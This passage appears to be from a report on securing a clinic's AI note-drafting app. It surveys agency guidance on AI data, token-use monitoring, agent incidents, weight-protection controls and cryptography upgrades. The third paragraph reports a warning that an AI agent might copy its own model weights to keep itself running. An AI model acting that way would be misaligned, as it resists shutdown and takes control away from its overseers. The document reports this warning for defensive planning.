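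CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced joint guidance on protecting the data used to train and operate AI systems. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's supply-chain guidance, updated in March 2026, is more useful for the hosted design. It advises customers to find out which suppliers can access their data, and to consider contracts that restrict its use for training, specify where it is stored and allow audits. The guidance doesn't cover where to keep weights or decryption keys.

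In October 2026, CISA and four allied agencies published advice on managing how many tokens an organisation's AI systems process. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* (2026), the agencies warn that a sudden rise may be a sign of data theft. The clinic could watch for such rises to detect a stolen API credential, but it might miss a thief who sent only a few requests.

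That month, NSA (2026) also announced joint advice with CISA and the standards institute NIST on incidents involving AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the advice is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, but can also apply to those that deploy them. It warns that an agent might copy model weights to keep itself running, which is a remote concern for an app that only drafts notes.

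NIST is also preparing more detailed security controls, the *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which will cover model weights. The title follows a September 2026 executive order that directed US agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By October 2026, NIST had released a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, but no finished controls that the clinic could follow.

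The clinic may also need to replace its encryption. On 2 December 2026, NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that US AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat but urged industry and government to upgrade their systems quickly. Medical records stay sensitive for decades, so a thief could copy the clinic's encrypted backups now and wait for a way to read them. The clinic should therefore use software whose encryption it can update, and delete old recordings on schedule.
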